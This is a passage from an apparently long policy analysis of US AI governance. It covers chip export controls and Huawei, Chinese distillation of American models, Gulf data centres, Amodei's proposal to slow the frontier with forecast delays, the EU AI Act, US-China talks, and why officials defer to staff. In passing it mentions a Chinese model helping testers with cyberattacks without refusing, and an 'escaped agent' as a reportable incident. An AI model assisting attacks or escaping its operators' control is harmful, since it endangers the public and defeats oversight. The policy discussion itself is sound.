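Some critics think the controls will eventually strengthen China by giving Huawei customers it could not otherwise have won. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang says his company has "dropped to zero" in China. Huawei can also improve its software with these customers' help. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading developers spent years finding its weaknesses, and Chinese developers can now do the same for Huawei. Once they adapt their models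 to Huawei's chips, they may have little reason to return to Nvidia even if Washington ends the controls.

In the short run, however, supply limits how many chips Huawei can sell. If it can already sell every chip it makes, more Nvidia chips would increase China's compute without reducing Huawei's output. The objection is weaker against controls on memory and chipmaking machines than against controls on finished chips, because the former restrict Huawei directly. China's government had been trying to build a domestic chip industry for years before 2022, so it would probably have protected Huawei even without the controls.

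Two figures that would help settle this are the number of chips Huawei can make using only Chinese memory and the number of China's best models trained entirely on Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run some popular models and are beginning to power training runs. If both figures rise quickly while Nvidia remains shut out, critics will have been right about the long-term effect.

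### Efficiency gains and copying

A chip shortage can make engineers more inventive. DeepSeek designed V4 to process long texts with much less computing and memory, and Chinese developers have released many efficient models that anyone can adapt. If a new method cuts the compute a model needs to a third, a country with a third of the chips can still reach last year's frontier.

American developers can use the same methods, especially when DeepSeek publishes them, and apply them to many more chips. Efficiency gains therefore help everyone and do not necessarily change who leads. But they weaken controls meant to keep a particular ability out of reach, such as a certain level of hacking skill, because that ability needs less compute every year. Training compute figures for comparable Chinese and American models would show whether Chinese developers have become more efficient than their rivals,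 but most companies no longer publish them.

The objection that developers can copy better models is harder to answer. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one, which usually takes less compute than developing the same abilities independently. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If developers that are behind can copy with little compute, chip controls may never widen the gap beyond a few months, however scarce chips become.

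A copied model still needs chips to run, so distillation does little to help a company run AI at a large scale. It also helps a company catch up more than overtake, because the company needs a better model to copy. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did well on many tests but poorly on the hardest exploits. Researchers could test this by tracking Chinese models after American companies block suspicious accounts. If the models then fall further behind, especially on new kinds of tasks, copying had been hiding the effect of the chip shortage.

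### Minerals and lost sales

China can also retaliate. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which go into magnets, electronics and weapons. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a day after BIS tightened its chip controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the return of H20 sales in July 2025 to China's supply of magnets. In October 2025 China announced far broader export rules on rare earths. The two governments soon reached the truce under which BIS suspended its affiliates rule and China suspended many of its own restrictions.

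The controls may therefore last only as long as the United States can tolerate the retaliation. This limits Washington's power, but China's willingness to bargain for looser controls suggests that chips matter to it. How long the United States can hold out depends on how soon factories would have to stop without Chinese minerals, how large their reserves are, and how quickly other countries can build refineries. Governments and companies keep much of this information secret.

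Chip controls also reduce American chip companies' sales. Nvidia's revenue from H20 chips fell by $4 billion in one quarter of 2025, when the company sold none of them in China, according to Geopolitechs. A company that loses a large market has less money for research, which could eventually weaken the American lead the controls are meant to protect.

So far, demand elsewhere has made up for most of this loss. Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing that quarter was $33.8 billion, 1% less than the quarter before and 50% more than a year earlier. While chips are scarce, a chip that Nvidia cannot sell in China usually goes to another customer, often an American one. The objection will become much stronger if Nvidia has unsold chips that only Chinese buyers want, or if it cuts its research budget.

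### Data centres in the Gulf and Southeast Asia

Licence rules have changed plans in countries that were not their main target. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and OpenAI would be a major user. The Commerce Department did not let G42 buy chips directly until November 2025, when it allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each, on conditions for security and reporting. The licences allowed only a small part of what the Gulf states had planned. By the export rules' measure, 35,000 of these chips have at least as much computing power as 80,000 H100s, or about as much as Huawei has at Horinger.

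The rules have also influenced which equipment Gulf companies use. G42 said it had removed Huawei equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The Diffusion Rule would have formally required cloud companies seeking its special licences to submit plans for limiting Chinese equipment in their data centres, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025).

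The effect of licences is hard to separate from other causes of delay in the Gulf. In April 2026, Epoch AI warned that the war in Iran could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

In Southeast Asia, the controls at first had nearly the opposite effect, because Chinese demand for rented chips brought business to local data centres. Some chips shipped to Malaysia apparently went on to China. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Trade statistics often disagree, but a difference of more than $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling.

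The November 2026 rule could end much of the rental business, but it is too recent for its effects to appear in construction figures. If investors cancel projects in 2027, Malaysia will lose data centres because of a policy aimed at China. If American cloud companies take over the sites, the region will keep about the same amount of computing power, but companies under US jurisdiction will own more of it.

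## Whether rules for American developers change AI outside the United States

Export controls limit what companies abroad can buy. A rule on how OpenAI or Anthropic trains its models would have no direct legal force in China or France, but it could still affect AI abroad in four ways. Developers sell the same models worldwide, foreign companies copy American methods, other governments copy American laws, and China may accept limits more readily if the United States has accepted them first.

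### How a domestic rule travels

A developer that changes a model to satisfy federal officials will usually sell the changed version everywhere, as it would if a strict state law required the change. If the Commerce Department suspended a model's deployment under the FRONTIER Act, a bank in Brazil that uses the model would probably lose access too.

Foreign customers have few alternatives as good as the best American models. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* A Brazilian bank could still download a Chinese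 model that is a few months behind, so American rules matter most for the newest abilities.

Foreign developers also learn from American models. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. It includes distillation, buying training data months later at a fraction of the price, reading about new techniques and stealing secrets. According to the article, Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges with Claude, mainly on software engineering and long tasks. Copying seems to pass on abilities more reliably than safeguards, since Kimi K3 helped testers with cyberattacks without refusing. An American rule that delays a dangerous ability may therefore also delay it abroad, but better safeguards in American models may not spread through copying.

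There is less evidence that governments copy American AI laws. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies its safety duties to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Korean officials may have borrowed the number, or they may have wanted a high threshold. The European Union chose a lower one, 10^25 operations.

KMUW's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, the co-founder, thinks AI rivals, including the United States and China, could negotiate while they compete. He points to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons while competing to build them.

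### Amodei's proposal and the administration's reply

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the whole frontier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make their systems behave as intended. He did not propose to halt training. His plan has three steps:

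1. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that this would need an antitrust exemption from the US government.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, taking the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

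Amodei also wanted to keep China from overtaking. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supported limits on China's access to chips and chipmaking machines, and measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation.

The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Trump said "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", according to Axadle's *US Politicians Back AI Development Despite Industry Warnings*. Jay Clayton of the Super Intelligence Force later made the same argument, that the risk of not being first is high. David Sacks told worried companies to slow down on their own and stop pretending they needed permission.

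Sacks is right that AI developers need no permission to slow down, but a company that slows down alone may mostly help its American rivals. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. A federal rule would bind all American developers, so the remaining competitive worry would be China.

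Opponents of such a rule argue that China will catch up if the federal government slows American developers, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than whatever harm the slowdown prevents.

### How the delay compares with the lead

Most estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months. ChinaTalk estimates nine months, adding two to the average seven-month gap between public releases because American companies often use their best models internally for months before selling them.

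The delay depends on the rule. On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress in a second essay for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help improve its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) uses a forecasting model from the research group AI Futures Project to estimate how much each measure would delay two milestones.

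| Waiting period for every improved model | AI can do all AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

Postponing the training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers would keep working in the meantime, so they would lose much less than six weeks of progress.

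These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even so, the United States would keep a lead of seven to nine months. If China did not slow down at all, the longer waiting period would still leave the United States ahead, but by an uncomfortable margin of five to seven months when AI could do all AI research, and two to five and a half months at the later milestone.

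Many proposed rules would delay developers much less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that the most discussed American safety bills mainly require the largest companies to disclose information. A company can publish a safety plan while it trains its next model, so the risk of losing the race with China is a very weak argument against requiring disclosure.

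This objection is much stronger against Amodei's larger goal, a delay of a year or two. That is longer than the American lead, so the United States could not achieve it through domestic rules alone unless China also slowed down. Amodei acknowledges that the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, which probably requires an international agreement.

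### Would Chinese developers slow down too?

ChinaTalk cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much Chinese developers depend on American ones. By its estimate, American laboratories should be about 13 months ahead because they have 16 times as much compute. Distillation, in which Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, cuts that lead by about 6.5 months, leaving a gap close to the one researchers observe.

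If that is right, a rule that delays releases might shrink the American lead over China only a little, or not at all. Suppose American companies kept building models but had to test each one for an extra six months before selling it. Chinese developers would also wait six more months for something to copy. The gap between released models might look smaller, while the gap between each side's best models, including unreleased ones, stayed the same or grew.

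A limit on compute would cost more, though less than people might expect. Sixteen is four doublings, so on this estimate each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months:

13 months ÷ 4 ≈ 3.3 months

American laboratories that gave up half their compute would therefore lose about three months of their lead. This figure is rough because it assumes that every doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead.

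The estimate for distillation is the weak point because it rests on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's own experiments with its R1 model. Chinese developers could also keep learning from models already on the market, so they would continue to catch up for some time after American developers slowed down. Overtaking the Americans would be harder, because there would be no more advanced models to copy.

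Better protection against copying would make Chinese progress depend less on American releases. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers can collect by 90 to 99%. If this lasts, the American lead should grow, but a later American slowdown would do less to slow China.

### Would a Chinese lead be worse?

Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape its rules and norms. An authoritarian government with the best models could use them for surveillance, repression and war. Anthropic has a commercial interest in American leadership, but the concern is still reasonable.

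Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he objects that supporters of the race rarely explain how a small advantage in models becomes military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all those factors.

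His second objection is more important. Which government gets advanced AI first matters a great deal if the main danger is government misuse. But if the main danger is that developers will lose control of their systems, a careless American company could cause the same disaster as a careless Chinese one, and a faster race makes that disaster more likely in both countries.

Racing could also provoke rivals. In 2025 former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and two co-authors warned that a country close to superintelligence might face cyberattacks or sabotage from them. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reports that several experts at RAND, a research organisation, thought this theory optimistic, because rivals would struggle to tell how far a project had got or to disable computing spread across many sites.

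Someone who accepts that a Chinese lead would be terrible can still support a 90-day waiting period, because the United States would probably stay ahead. The race argument is a reason to oppose long, unilateral slowdowns, but not American regulation in general.

### Could developers leave?

A developer that moved from San Francisco to Singapore to escape a strict federal law could not take its data centres with it, and most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. To build new data centres, it would need chips that are subject to American export rules, and by moving it would lose the licence exemption for American-owned recipients in Singapore.

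If Anthropic moved abroad to avoid regulators, many of its researchers might refuse to go, since rivals nearby would hire them. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, and American shareholders may not welcome such a move. The company would presumably want to keep its American customers, and Congress could apply the law to anyone who sells to them. The federal government can also restrict what Americans do abroad. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security barred Americans from supporting some advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence.

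Model weights are the easiest part of an AI company to move abroad, and with the Diffusion Rule gone, no general licence requirement applies to exporting them. A company that moved its weights could sell its existing model from abroad, but would still need a huge amount of compute to train the next one.

A more realistic way for a developer to avoid the law is to keep its headquarters in California and train its models in Abu Dhabi. Congress could prevent this by regulating the developer wherever it trains, instead of regulating data centres in the United States. Over a decade, strict rules might also lead founders to start companies abroad, and Congress could do little about that.

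### The European Union's approach

The European Union has power over American developers, although it has few developers of its own (Mistral, in Paris, is one). Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Developers who sell such models in the EU must document them and summarise their training data. If training a model took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover and can have a model withdrawn from the European market.

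OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for these duties in 2025, while Meta refused. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for this kind of influence, in which companies follow European rules elsewhere because one global standard is cheaper than several. The effect also weakens the case that Washington is uniquely important, because a similar American law would change less than it seems to if the largest developers already assess risks and report incidents to comply with EU rules.

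But the EU's power depends mostly on access to its market, and a developer can choose not to release a model there. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. The EU also has little power over a model that an American company uses only internally, such as the one behind the Hugging Face breach. The US government has distinctive power over training and internal use because it could send inspectors to the data centre and ask a court to enforce an order against the people running it.

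### The dialogue between the United States and China

After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange by November, while Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House gave no start date for the channel, and InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what information the governments would share.

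Progress since then has been modest. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November the two countries were setting up the channel and expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Neither government appears to have published any results from a November round by early December.

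The talks are far from the speed limit Amodei wants. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Chinese state media were hostile to Amodei's plan. Alberto quotes the Global Times calling it an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". An American offer to slow down may not persuade Beijing if it comes with tighter chip controls.

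A domestic rule could still make the incident channel more useful. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on when to notify each other. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting duty would give American officials much of the information they need to warn Beijing about an escaped agent.

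## Why senior officials defer to their staff

Junior federal employees share Washington's power over AI only if the officials who formally hold it often accept their staff's recommendations. An official defers to staff when she accepts a recommendation without reviewing its merits herself. Suppose a senator has to vote on an amendment that would lower the FRONTIER Act's threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. She defers to her aide if she votes no because he advised it and she trusts him, but she only consults him if she also hears from two developers and a safety group and then makes up her own mind.

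Formal delegation goes further than deference because it transfers legal power. The Commerce Secretary can authorise officials at BIS to decide on export licences, and any licence they sign is then valid. A senator cannot delegate her vote to an aide, however much she relies on him. Lawyers also use "deference" to mean judges accepting an agency's reading of an unclear statute, a practice the Supreme Court ended in *Loper Bright*.

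Outsiders can't easily tell when officials defer to their staff, because a secretary's signature on a memo looks the same whether the secretary signed it unread or agreed with it after studying the question for a week.

### Aides in Congress

*House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023) counts 9,247 people working for the House in 2023, and *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin, 2023) counts 6,019 working for the Senate in 2022. Both counts come from telephone directories, because neither chamber seems to publish an official total. The table shows the groups that matter most for legislation.

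| Employer | Staff | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| House members' offices | 6,680 | Advise one member on votes and bills; help constituents |
| House committees | 1,170 | Prepare hearings, bills and investigations on the committee's subjects |
| Senators' offices | 4,162 | Same as in House members' offices, with larger teams |
| Senate committees | 1,194 | Same as on House committees |

An average House office has 15 employees, about eight in Washington and the rest in the member's district. A senator has about 25 in Washington. Few of these people work on policy. Awan estimates in *When Interns Become Infrastructure* that legislative staff make up about 21% of the House's workforce, counting interns, or about four people in an average member's office. They divide all of federal policy among themselves, so the aide who handles AI may also handle energy, telecommunications and trade.

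No official count of the aides who work on AI seems to exist. One per House and Senate office would make 541, but most would spend only part of their time on it. Committee aides can specialise more. The House Energy and Commerce Committee had 88 staff in 2023 and the Senate Commerce Committee had 71 in 2022, though these committees also cover subjects as different as health care and fisheries.

House staff pay is modest for Washington. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member and Committee Offices, 2024*, median pay in a House member's office, in 2025 dollars, was $58,920 for staff assistants, who are often in their first job, $78,605 for legislative assistants, and $120,715 for legislative directors, who run the office's policy work. An AI developer can pay an experienced policy expert several times what a legislative assistant makes.

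Senior aides often stay for years. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, found that chiefs of staff and legislative directors had worked for their member for an average of about five years and in Congress for nine. Junior aides often leave or move up within two or three years. Older figures from the Congressional Research Service don't support the usual complaint that turnover keeps getting worse. Between 2006 and 2016, median tenure in House members' offices did not change for 13 kinds of job and rose by at least six months for three.

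Awan reports that the House had 1,574 staff assistants, legislative correspondents and similar aides in 2025, down from 1,883 in 2016, and that members' offices employed more than 5,750 interns during 2025. Only 13% of interns since 2009 have stayed in the House or returned to it. LegiStorm's *Congress and state legislatures 2025 in review* found nearly 75% more staff turnover in Republican House offices than in Democratic ones.

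Many more aides will change jobs in January 2027, when Democrats take over both chambers. Under a rule the Senate adopted in 1977, committees divide their staff roughly in proportion to each party's members, and the minority gets at least a third of the staff budget. Republican committee aides who worked on AI bills in 2026 may therefore lose their jobs just as the bills have to start over.

### White House staff, agency staff and fellows

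The President probably has a few dozen AI advisers, mainly in the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council. They prepare options for him, settle disputes between departments and check whether agencies have done what he ordered.

Turnover in these jobs has been high. NPR (2026) reports that 29% of senior White House staff left their positions in the first year of Trump's second term, compared with an average of about 10% under the six presidents before him. Most of these departures were promotions, according to NPR, but the Washington Examiner's *Trump White House sees high turnover rate in second term* reports that many of those who left were National Security Council officials who resigned under pressure.

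Agencies employ far more specialists. BIS alone had between 500 and 600 staff in 2024, including engineers who assess chips, analysts who study foreign buyers, and investigators. Agency lawyers have a different kind of influence, because a secretary will rarely choose an option that they say would probably lose in court.

Fellows work in a government office for a year or two, often paid by an outside organisation. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to Congress as fellows since the 1970s, and TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service place people with technical knowledge. An office that can't match a developer's salary can therefore get an AI specialist for free. Critics point out that Horizon's money has come largely from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with strong views on AI risk, so its fellows may share those views. An official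 who knows who pays a fellow can allow for this, but the public often doesn't know who is paying.

### Time, knowledge and trust

The simplest reason for deference is that senior officials are busy. The average House member represents more than 750,000 people (Kornberg and Whitehead, 2026, *Eight Solutions to Unstick Congress*). She also raises money, sits on several committees and flies home most weekends. In 2016 the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises members' offices, surveyed 184 senior aides (Good Authority, *Congress just doesn't know enough to do its job well. Here's why*). Only 6% were very satisfied that members had enough time and resources to understand and consider policy, while 62% were dissatisfied (results reproduced in Brookings, *Congress has a capacity problem*).

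Staff also usually know more about the details. Few senators could say whether 12 million TPP is a lot of computing power, but a good aide can find out in an afternoon. One exception is Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsor, who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and needs less help with the technology than most of his colleagues.

But aides may know little about AI. In the 2016 survey, only 15% of respondents were very satisfied that staff had the knowledge and skills to support their members. The *Congressional Capacity Brief*, based on surveys of nearly 800 aides in 2017 and 2019, describes congressional staff as overworked, underpaid and short of policy experience. LegBranch's *Staff have the skills to assist Congress, but they need more resources* (2018), however, reports that most aides thought their office or committee had the skills to draft laws and conduct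 oversight. These findings are compatible, since an aide can know how to write a bill without knowing how developers train a model. Aides were also judging their own offices, which probably made them generous.

Congress has lost some of its own sources of expertise. A new Republican majority under Newt Gingrich cut House committee staff from 1,947 in 1994 to 1,258 a year later, and the number has never recovered. The same majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had explained scientific questions to members. An aide who can't get an answer from an expert inside Congress may ask a think tank or a developer's lobbyist. A member who relies on that aide is then partly relying on the lobbyist without realizing it.

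Staff can also decide what a senior official considers, by choosing which meetings to accept, which letters to mention and which options to put in a briefing. Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* that congressional offices seek out opinions as well as receive them. An aide who asks three start-ups but no safety researchers about an audit requirement has already influenced the member's view of it.

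Trust then builds through repeated work. The member may spend an hour questioning a new aide about a first memo on export controls. After 50 memos without an embarrassing mistake, she may read only the recommendation. This makes sense, because checking everything would defeat the purpose of having staff, but she becomes less likely to notice an aide's errors as her trust grows.

Principals defer less to their staff on questions they care about personally. Trump himself called off the signing of an AI testing order in May 2026, and he has repeatedly stated his own view on selling Nvidia's best chips to China. As AI becomes a bigger issue with voters, principals will probably make more of the high-profile decisions themselves and leave technical questions, such as how to count compute, to staff.

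### From an analyst's draft to the Secretary's signature

Suppose that in 2027 cloud companies ask the Commerce Secretary to raise the limit in the remote access rule from 12 million to 24 million TPP, and BIS gives the question to an analyst two years out of graduate school.

The analyst has to decide how to measure the effect of doubling the limit. A data centre at the present limit would need about 10.6 years to train a frontier model. Doubling the limit would cut this to 5.3 years, which is still far too slow for a frontier developer, so the change looks harmless. But it would also let a Chinese company serve twice as many users from each data centre, which makes it look like a large concession. Both calculations are correct. If the analyst puts only the first in her summary, she has come close to recommending approval.

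Her draft lists five options: keep the limit, double it, quadruple it, exempt certain industries, or wait for a year of data. Her office director cuts the option to quadruple it because the White House would never accept it. The industry exemption is also cut, after a lawyer objects that it would be hard to define. The departments of Defense, State and Energy comment, and Defense wants the summary to mention the number of users. The Under Secretary who runs BIS adds his recommendation to double the limit.

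The Secretary receives two pages with three options and spaces to mark "approve", "disapprove" or "discuss". He reads them between meetings, asks whether Defense objects, and approves. The decision is legally his, but he doesn't know that there were originally five options and that someone removed two before the pages reached him.

At least four people senior to the analyst could have changed her draft, and the Defense Department did, so she did not decide the question either. Her influence was greatest where nobody had a reason to check her work. A different process could have left her out entirely. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the actual remote access rule.

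### When it pays to let an aide decide

Political scientists use a simple model to work out when a principal should leave a decision to someone better informed. Imagine a scale of how strict an AI rule turns out to be in practice. The Secretary wants an outcome of 0. Positive numbers mean the rule is stricter than he wants, and negative numbers mean it is laxer. What he gets is

outcome = policy + shock

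The shock is everything he can't predict when he chooses the policy, such as how fast chips will improve. It is equally likely to fall anywhere between −R and R. His loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and 0, so missing by 4 is four times as bad as missing by 2.

If the Secretary decides without knowing the shock, his best choice is a policy of 0. The outcome then equals the shock, and his average loss is the average of the shock's square:

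average loss = R²/3

Now suppose an aide knows the shock but wants the outcome to be b instead of 0. If the aide decides, he sets the policy at b minus the shock. The two shocks cancel out, the outcome is always b, and the Secretary's loss is b². Letting the aide decide is therefore better for the Secretary when

b² < R²/3, or |b| < R/√3

If R is 6, the Secretary's average loss from deciding alone is 12, so he should delegate to any aide whose goal is within about 3.5 of his own. For example, he should delegate to an aide whose goal is 3 away from his, because his loss would be 9, but decide for himself if the aide's goal is 4 away, because delegating would raise his loss to 16.

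If R doubles to 12, the average loss from deciding alone rises to 48 and the limit on b rises to about 6.9. The Secretary should now defer to the aide who wants 4, although the aide's views haven't changed. This is the main reason to expect a lot of deference on AI. Officials find it very hard to predict what a rule will do when models, chips and prices all change within a year, so an aide who understands these things is valuable to them even if they disagree.

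That argument assumes that the aide really does understand them. If the aide can predict only part of the shock and his remaining error has an average square of v, delegating costs b² + v, and it pays only when

b² < R²/3 − v

With R at 12 and v at 39, the aide's goal has to be within 3 of the Secretary's, whereas the limit was 3.5 for a well-informed aide when R was 6. More uncertainty about AI therefore justifies more deference only if staff reduce much of that uncertainty. If neither the Secretary nor the staff can predict the effects, the Secretary gains nothing by delegating to someone with different goals. He might do better to choose a policy that is easy to reverse.

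The model also leaves out careers. An aide who wants a promotion has a reason to pursue the Secretary's goals instead of his own, which brings b closer to 0. An aide who hopes to work for an AI developer next year may have the opposite incentive. Principals also tend to hire people who agree with them, so large differences between principals and aides should be less common than under random hiring.

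The model also leaves out rival advisers. In the imaginary memo, the Defense Department added the number of users because its priorities differed from BIS's. A principal who hears from advisers with opposing goals can learn a lot from what they dispute without becoming an expert, though this works badly when they all rely on the same source of information. The Secretary can also reject a recommendation, whereas in the model he gives the decision away completely.

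### How well aides represent their principals

Malbin (1980), in *Unelected representatives*, studied congressional aides in the 1970s, when their numbers were growing quickly. According to Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues' summary of his fieldwork, some aides were effective surrogates for their members and constituents, but many others were entrepreneurs who shaped legislation on their own. In the model's terms, the entrepreneurs had a larger b, or at least acted on it more. The research is old, and House committees now have far fewer aides, but it is useful because Malbin watched aides at work instead of relying only on what they said about themselves.

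An aide can also misrepresent a principal by accident. In August 2016 Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues emailed the chiefs of staff and legislative directors in every House and Senate office. They asked what percentage of the member's constituents would agree with each of five policies: background checks for gun sales, limits on carbon dioxide, repeal of the Affordable Care Act, infrastructure spending and a higher minimum wage. They then compared the guesses with estimates of constituents' opinions from large national surveys.

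The aides often badly misjudged support for policies. 91% underestimated support for background checks, and 78% underestimated it for carbon dioxide limits. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the health law, while nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. Aides who personally supported a policy gave estimates 17 to 36 percentage points higher than aides who opposed it, depending on the issue. Long service in Congress did not make aides more accurate, so the experience that earns a member's trust may not improve an aide's ability to judge support for a policy.

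More than 80% of the aides said that constituents' opinions or messages were very or extremely important to their advice. They apparently tried to represent voters but mistook their own views, or those of people they heard from, for the voters' views. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and other mass-membership groups made larger errors, though this correlation can't show which caused which.

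Two experiments within the survey tested for outside influence more directly. In the first, half the aides saw four statements, and the other half saw the same four plus a sensitive fifth, which was that they had developed a new perspective on a policy after speaking with a group that had given money to their member's campaign. Each aide reported only how many statements were true, so nobody had to admit to the sensitive one. The averages were 2.84 and 3.30, which implies about 45% of aides agreed with the sensitive statement. The margin of error was large, and a difference this large could have arisen by chance about one time in ten.

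In the second experiment, aides imagined receiving letters about a bill. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62% of aides considered the letters at least somewhat representative of constituents' opinions. The figure was 34% for ordinary constituents and 29% for members of a non-profit group. Each version went to only 17 to 36 aides, but differences this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

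A more serious weakness of the survey as a whole is that only 101 aides from 91 offices answered, 9.6% of those invited. They resembled other senior aides in most respects, although Democrats were overrepresented. Low response rates are common in this field. *State of the Congress 2024* (2024) reports that when the Congressional Management Foundation repeated its own survey in 2023, about 138 of the more than 2,700 senior aides it invited responded.

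Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues measured what aides believed but not how those beliefs affected votes, and none of the five policies concerned AI. Aides had heard from voters about guns and health care for years, so they may be even worse at guessing opinions on a newer subject such as audits of AI developers. If employees' letters are as persuasive as the experiment suggests, a large developer could make its position look popular by asking its staff to write to Congress. A member who ignored her aides might still misjudge her voters, since earlier research found that state politicians also overestimated how conservative their voters were.

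## Who writes the text of bills, orders and rules

An aide who writes an amendment influences what every senator votes on, rather than just how one senator votes. Drafters choose the operative words, which create a duty or a power, and the definitions, thresholds, deadlines and exceptions that determine how far it extends. For example, if a bill says that the Commerce Secretary "shall" suspend a dangerous model, he has to do it, whereas "may" lets him decide not to.

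Drafters also make choices by leaving terms undefined. The remote access rule of November 2026, which restricts renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, does not define "remote access". Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to restricted companies need a licence to continue, but WilmerHale notes that the rule does not define "significant" either. The word probably refers to the rule's limit of 12 million TPP, but a company that relies on this reading takes a risk. The phrase "for an entity" in an older rule has caused a larger dispute, over whether past rentals were legal.

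In Washington, whoever controls the master copy of a document "has the pen". Other offices send comments, and that person decides which to accept and how to word the changes. The first draft matters because a reviewer with two days to comment usually corrects sentences and rarely proposes a different structure. Reviewers are also more likely to notice a bad provision than a missing one.

Political scientists study this advantage with models of agenda-setting. Suppose the law gives developers 360 hours to report an incident. The official who must approve a new rule wants 72 hours, and she judges any other deadline by its distance from 72. The drafter wants 24 hours and proposes that. His draft is 48 hours from her ideal and the current law is 288 hours from it, so she prefers his draft to no change. He gets his 24 hours if she can only accept or reject the draft, but he loses his advantage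 if she can edit it, because she will change the deadline to 72.

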